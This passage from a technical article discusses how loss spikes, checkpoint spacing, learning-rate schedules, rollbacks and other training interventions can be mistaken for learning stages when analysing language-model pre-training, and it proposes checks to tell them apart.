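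A footnote in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, by Chang, Tu and Bergen, gives the most direct measurement of a spike's effect on such a signal. They trained five 124-million-parameter models and compared the models' surprisal on the same million tokens. Around step 500,000, one model's loss rose slightly for a while, and the average correlation between pairs of models dipped. Four of the ten pairs included that model, so a disturbance in one run was enough to affect the average for all five.

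The average loss can hide changes on individual tokens or make a change on a few tokens look widespread. Chang and colleagues found that the loss on individual tokens often jumped or dropped while the overall loss fell smoothly. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a small share of tokens with losses above 100 accounted for most of the apparent height of fast spikes. If the loss on 1% of tokens rose by 100 nats and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by 1 nat but the median would hardly move. Plotting the median alongside the average would show whether a spike affected most predictions or only a few.

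### Spikes between checkpoints

Most detectors use saved checkpoints, so a spike affects them only if a checkpoint falls inside it. If checkpoints are s steps apart and a spike lasting L steps begins at a random time, the chance of this is L/s, provided L is no greater than s.

| Spike | Gap between checkpoints | Checkpoints inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, typical of K2-Horizon's largest model | 5,000 steps | 1 chance in 1,250 |
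| 200 steps | 1,000 steps, as in PolyPythias | 1 chance in 5 |
| 200 steps | about 12,600 steps, as in Chang and colleagues' runs at step 500,000 | 1 chance in 63 |
| 2,000 steps, as in BigScience's 104B | 1,000 steps | 2 |
| 29,400 steps, K2-65B's first long spike | 864 steps | 34 |

The more spikes a run has, the more likely it is that a checkpoint falls within one. With ten separate 200-step spikes and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the probability that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This probability depends on how long the measured quantity stays disturbed, which may be longer than the rise in loss. The loss log, which usually covers every step, shows whether a particular checkpoint was saved during a spike.

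A long spike can look like a stage of learning on a plot of states. K2-65B's first long spike covers about as many checkpoints as each of the last four states in the 14M PolyPythias training maps, so its duration would not distinguish it from a stage.

### Boundaries that engineers create

Interventions can produce false boundaries even where no spike remains in the data. Learning-rate changes are the most common. Van der Wal and colleagues found that representation shift roughly followed the learning-rate schedule, peaking near step 2,000, when the warmup ended, and then declining to about 20° by the end of training. Smaller steps move the weights less between checkpoints, so a cut in the learning rate can look like the start of a more settled stage. Checkpoint spacing has a similar effect. The gap between saved PolyPythias checkpoints grows until step 1,000, which could explain part of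 the early rise.

A plausible explanation based on the learning-rate schedule can still be wrong. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) describes a sudden change in the distribution of Pythia's attention weights at about step 20,000, in every model size examined. The post suggests the end of warmup as one possible cause, but warmup ended about 18,000 steps earlier in the recipe that PolyPythias reused. The original Pythia models were all trained on the same text in the same order, so something in the data could explain why the change came at the same step in all of them. The PolyPythias runs used other data orders, so they could be used to test this explanation.

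Rollbacks can also mislead a detector. When a run resumes from an old checkpoint, the weights are continuous at that point, but the log then contains two versions of the same steps. Mixing checkpoints from both branches could make a model appear to lose and regain abilities. The deepest rollback of the 7B model in *K2-Horizon* discarded 22,124 steps. *K2-V2* analyzes spikes using a "clean" run reconstructed from the chain of checkpoints that led to the final model.

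How much a change in batch size matters to a stage detector depends on how large the change is. Marin reduced the batch size of its 32B model from 8,192 to 7,680 sequences between steps 18,500 and 21,010 because it had lost some of its hardware. This would have raised the gradient noise by only about 3%. Doubling or halving the batch size would be much easier to mistake for a stage.

Adding normalization changes what some measurements mean. QK-norm cancels any rescaling of the query weights, so adding it to Marin's 32B model made the loss flat in a direction where it may not have been flat before. The LLC could therefore fall even if the model's predictions stayed the same.

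A planned change of training phase can combine several of these effects. Five of the six K2-Horizon models began mid-training from an average of their last few pretraining checkpoints, weights that had never existed during training. The learning rate rose again, the context grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the data changed. A detector would almost certainly find a boundary there, but could not attribute it to any one of these changes.

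### Delete, keep or label

Researchers can delete the data around a spike, keep it as ordinary data, or label it and test whether the model differs before and after. Labelling works best for the cases in this table, but it leaves some unresolved.

| Case | Delete | Keep | Label and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B's splice | learning-rate cuts remain | cuts can look like stages | finds a difference but not its cause |
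| K2-65B's first long spike | nothing left to show recovery | spike looks like a stage | shows damage; recovery unclear |
| Marin's shuffling shift | no end point for the deletion | false boundary in training loss | rules out a broad change in the model |
| PolyPythias forks | hides the start of lasting damage | outliers can distort the map | finds lasting damage but not its cause |

The test needs a standard for how much a model changes anyway. If d is a measure of the difference between two checkpoints, such as the angle that van der Wal and colleagues used, a simple standard is

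$$r = \frac{d(\text{before},\,\text{after})}{\text{typical } d \text{ over quiet stretches of the same length}}$$

The quiet stretches should come from a similar point in training and have a similar learning rate. An r near 1 suggests that the spike left no unusual change in that measure. A much larger r needs explaining, and the cause could still be an intervention.

Deleting spikes from the OPT-175B record would achieve little, because the rollbacks had already removed the divergences from the final history and the learning-rate cuts would remain. A before-and-after test would correctly show that the model had improved, but it could not separate the effect of a cut from ordinary learning without a branch trained at the old rate. The smaller OPT models could help a little. If they went through the same change at a similar perplexity without a cut, the cut probably did not cause it.

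**K2-65B.** The final run contains neither long spike, so how to treat them matters only when studying the spike branches. Deleting the spike would remove everything after checkpoint 160 on the first branch, while keeping it could lead a detector to report a new stage. Labelling works better here than in any other large run, because the matching normal checkpoints control for ordinary learning and no quiet stretch is needed. But the branch may have ended too soon to show whether any damage would have lasted.

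In the Marin 32B run, the shift caused by shuffling began about 2,000 steps before the cooldown ended and never reversed, so deleting it would mean deleting the rest of the run. If the shift were kept, a detector would report a clear change point. A test on evaluation text would correctly show no broad change in the model, but it could miss a change in a narrow skill that the text hardly covers.

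In PolyPythias, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model had loss spikes and produced poor models. Deleting the spikes from the data would remove any visible reason for the poor results. Treating the two runs as ordinary data would let them influence the states used to describe the other eight runs. Defining the states on the stable runs and then applying them to the two outliers avoids this, but it still cannot show whether the spikes caused the poor results.

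Labelling also preserves evidence of real transitions that look like disturbances. Hoogland and colleagues note that two measures of model complexity spiked in the *Sudden Drops in the Loss* experiments just as the model acquired attention patterns that reflect syntax. These spikes were not in the loss, but a rule that automatically removed outliers from every signal would have removed the evidence of the transition.

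### Four checks before calling a change a stage

Held-out loss separates changes in the model from changes in its training text. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) shows why training loss is not enough. Sorting the examples by their influence on the model caused large spikes in training loss, perhaps because the batches became less varied. The study measured spike severity by dividing the current loss by the lowest earlier loss. More severe spikes were not associated with significantly worse benchmark results on any of its three datasets. Held-out loss should be measured on the same text at every checkpoint, and tests of particular skills can detect changes that the average loss hides.

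The "after" checkpoint should come well after the loss has recovered. The minimum wait is the time it takes for the spike's contribution to Adam's second-moment estimate to fall by 99%, which is about 90 steps with a β₂ of 0.95 or 4,600 with 0.999. Waiting much longer than necessary makes the comparison harder to interpret, because ordinary learning also changes the model. Using several later checkpoints helps distinguish a lasting difference from one that is still shrinking.

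A change that is a regular part of learning should recur at a similar point when the model is retrained with different seeds, unlike a chance spike. The seeds need to vary the data order as well as the initial weights, or the same stretch of text could disturb every run at the same step. Even then, a recurring boundary could come from the learning-rate schedule, which all the runs share. Late boundaries also vary naturally between runs. In three of Hoogland and colleagues' five runs, the last stage split into further parts.

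Researchers can use the intervention log to look for causes of a stage boundary that comparing seeds cannot reveal. The retrospective on Marin's 32B run gives the timing of at least eight changes to the batch size, clipping, architecture or data over 192,000 steps. A randomly placed boundary would fall within 1,000 steps of one of these changes about 8% of the time. A match is therefore a good reason to suspect that the change caused the boundary, though not proof. Researchers could then repeat the analysis separately on the steps before and after the change, so that the jump between them cannot affect where the other boundaries fall.
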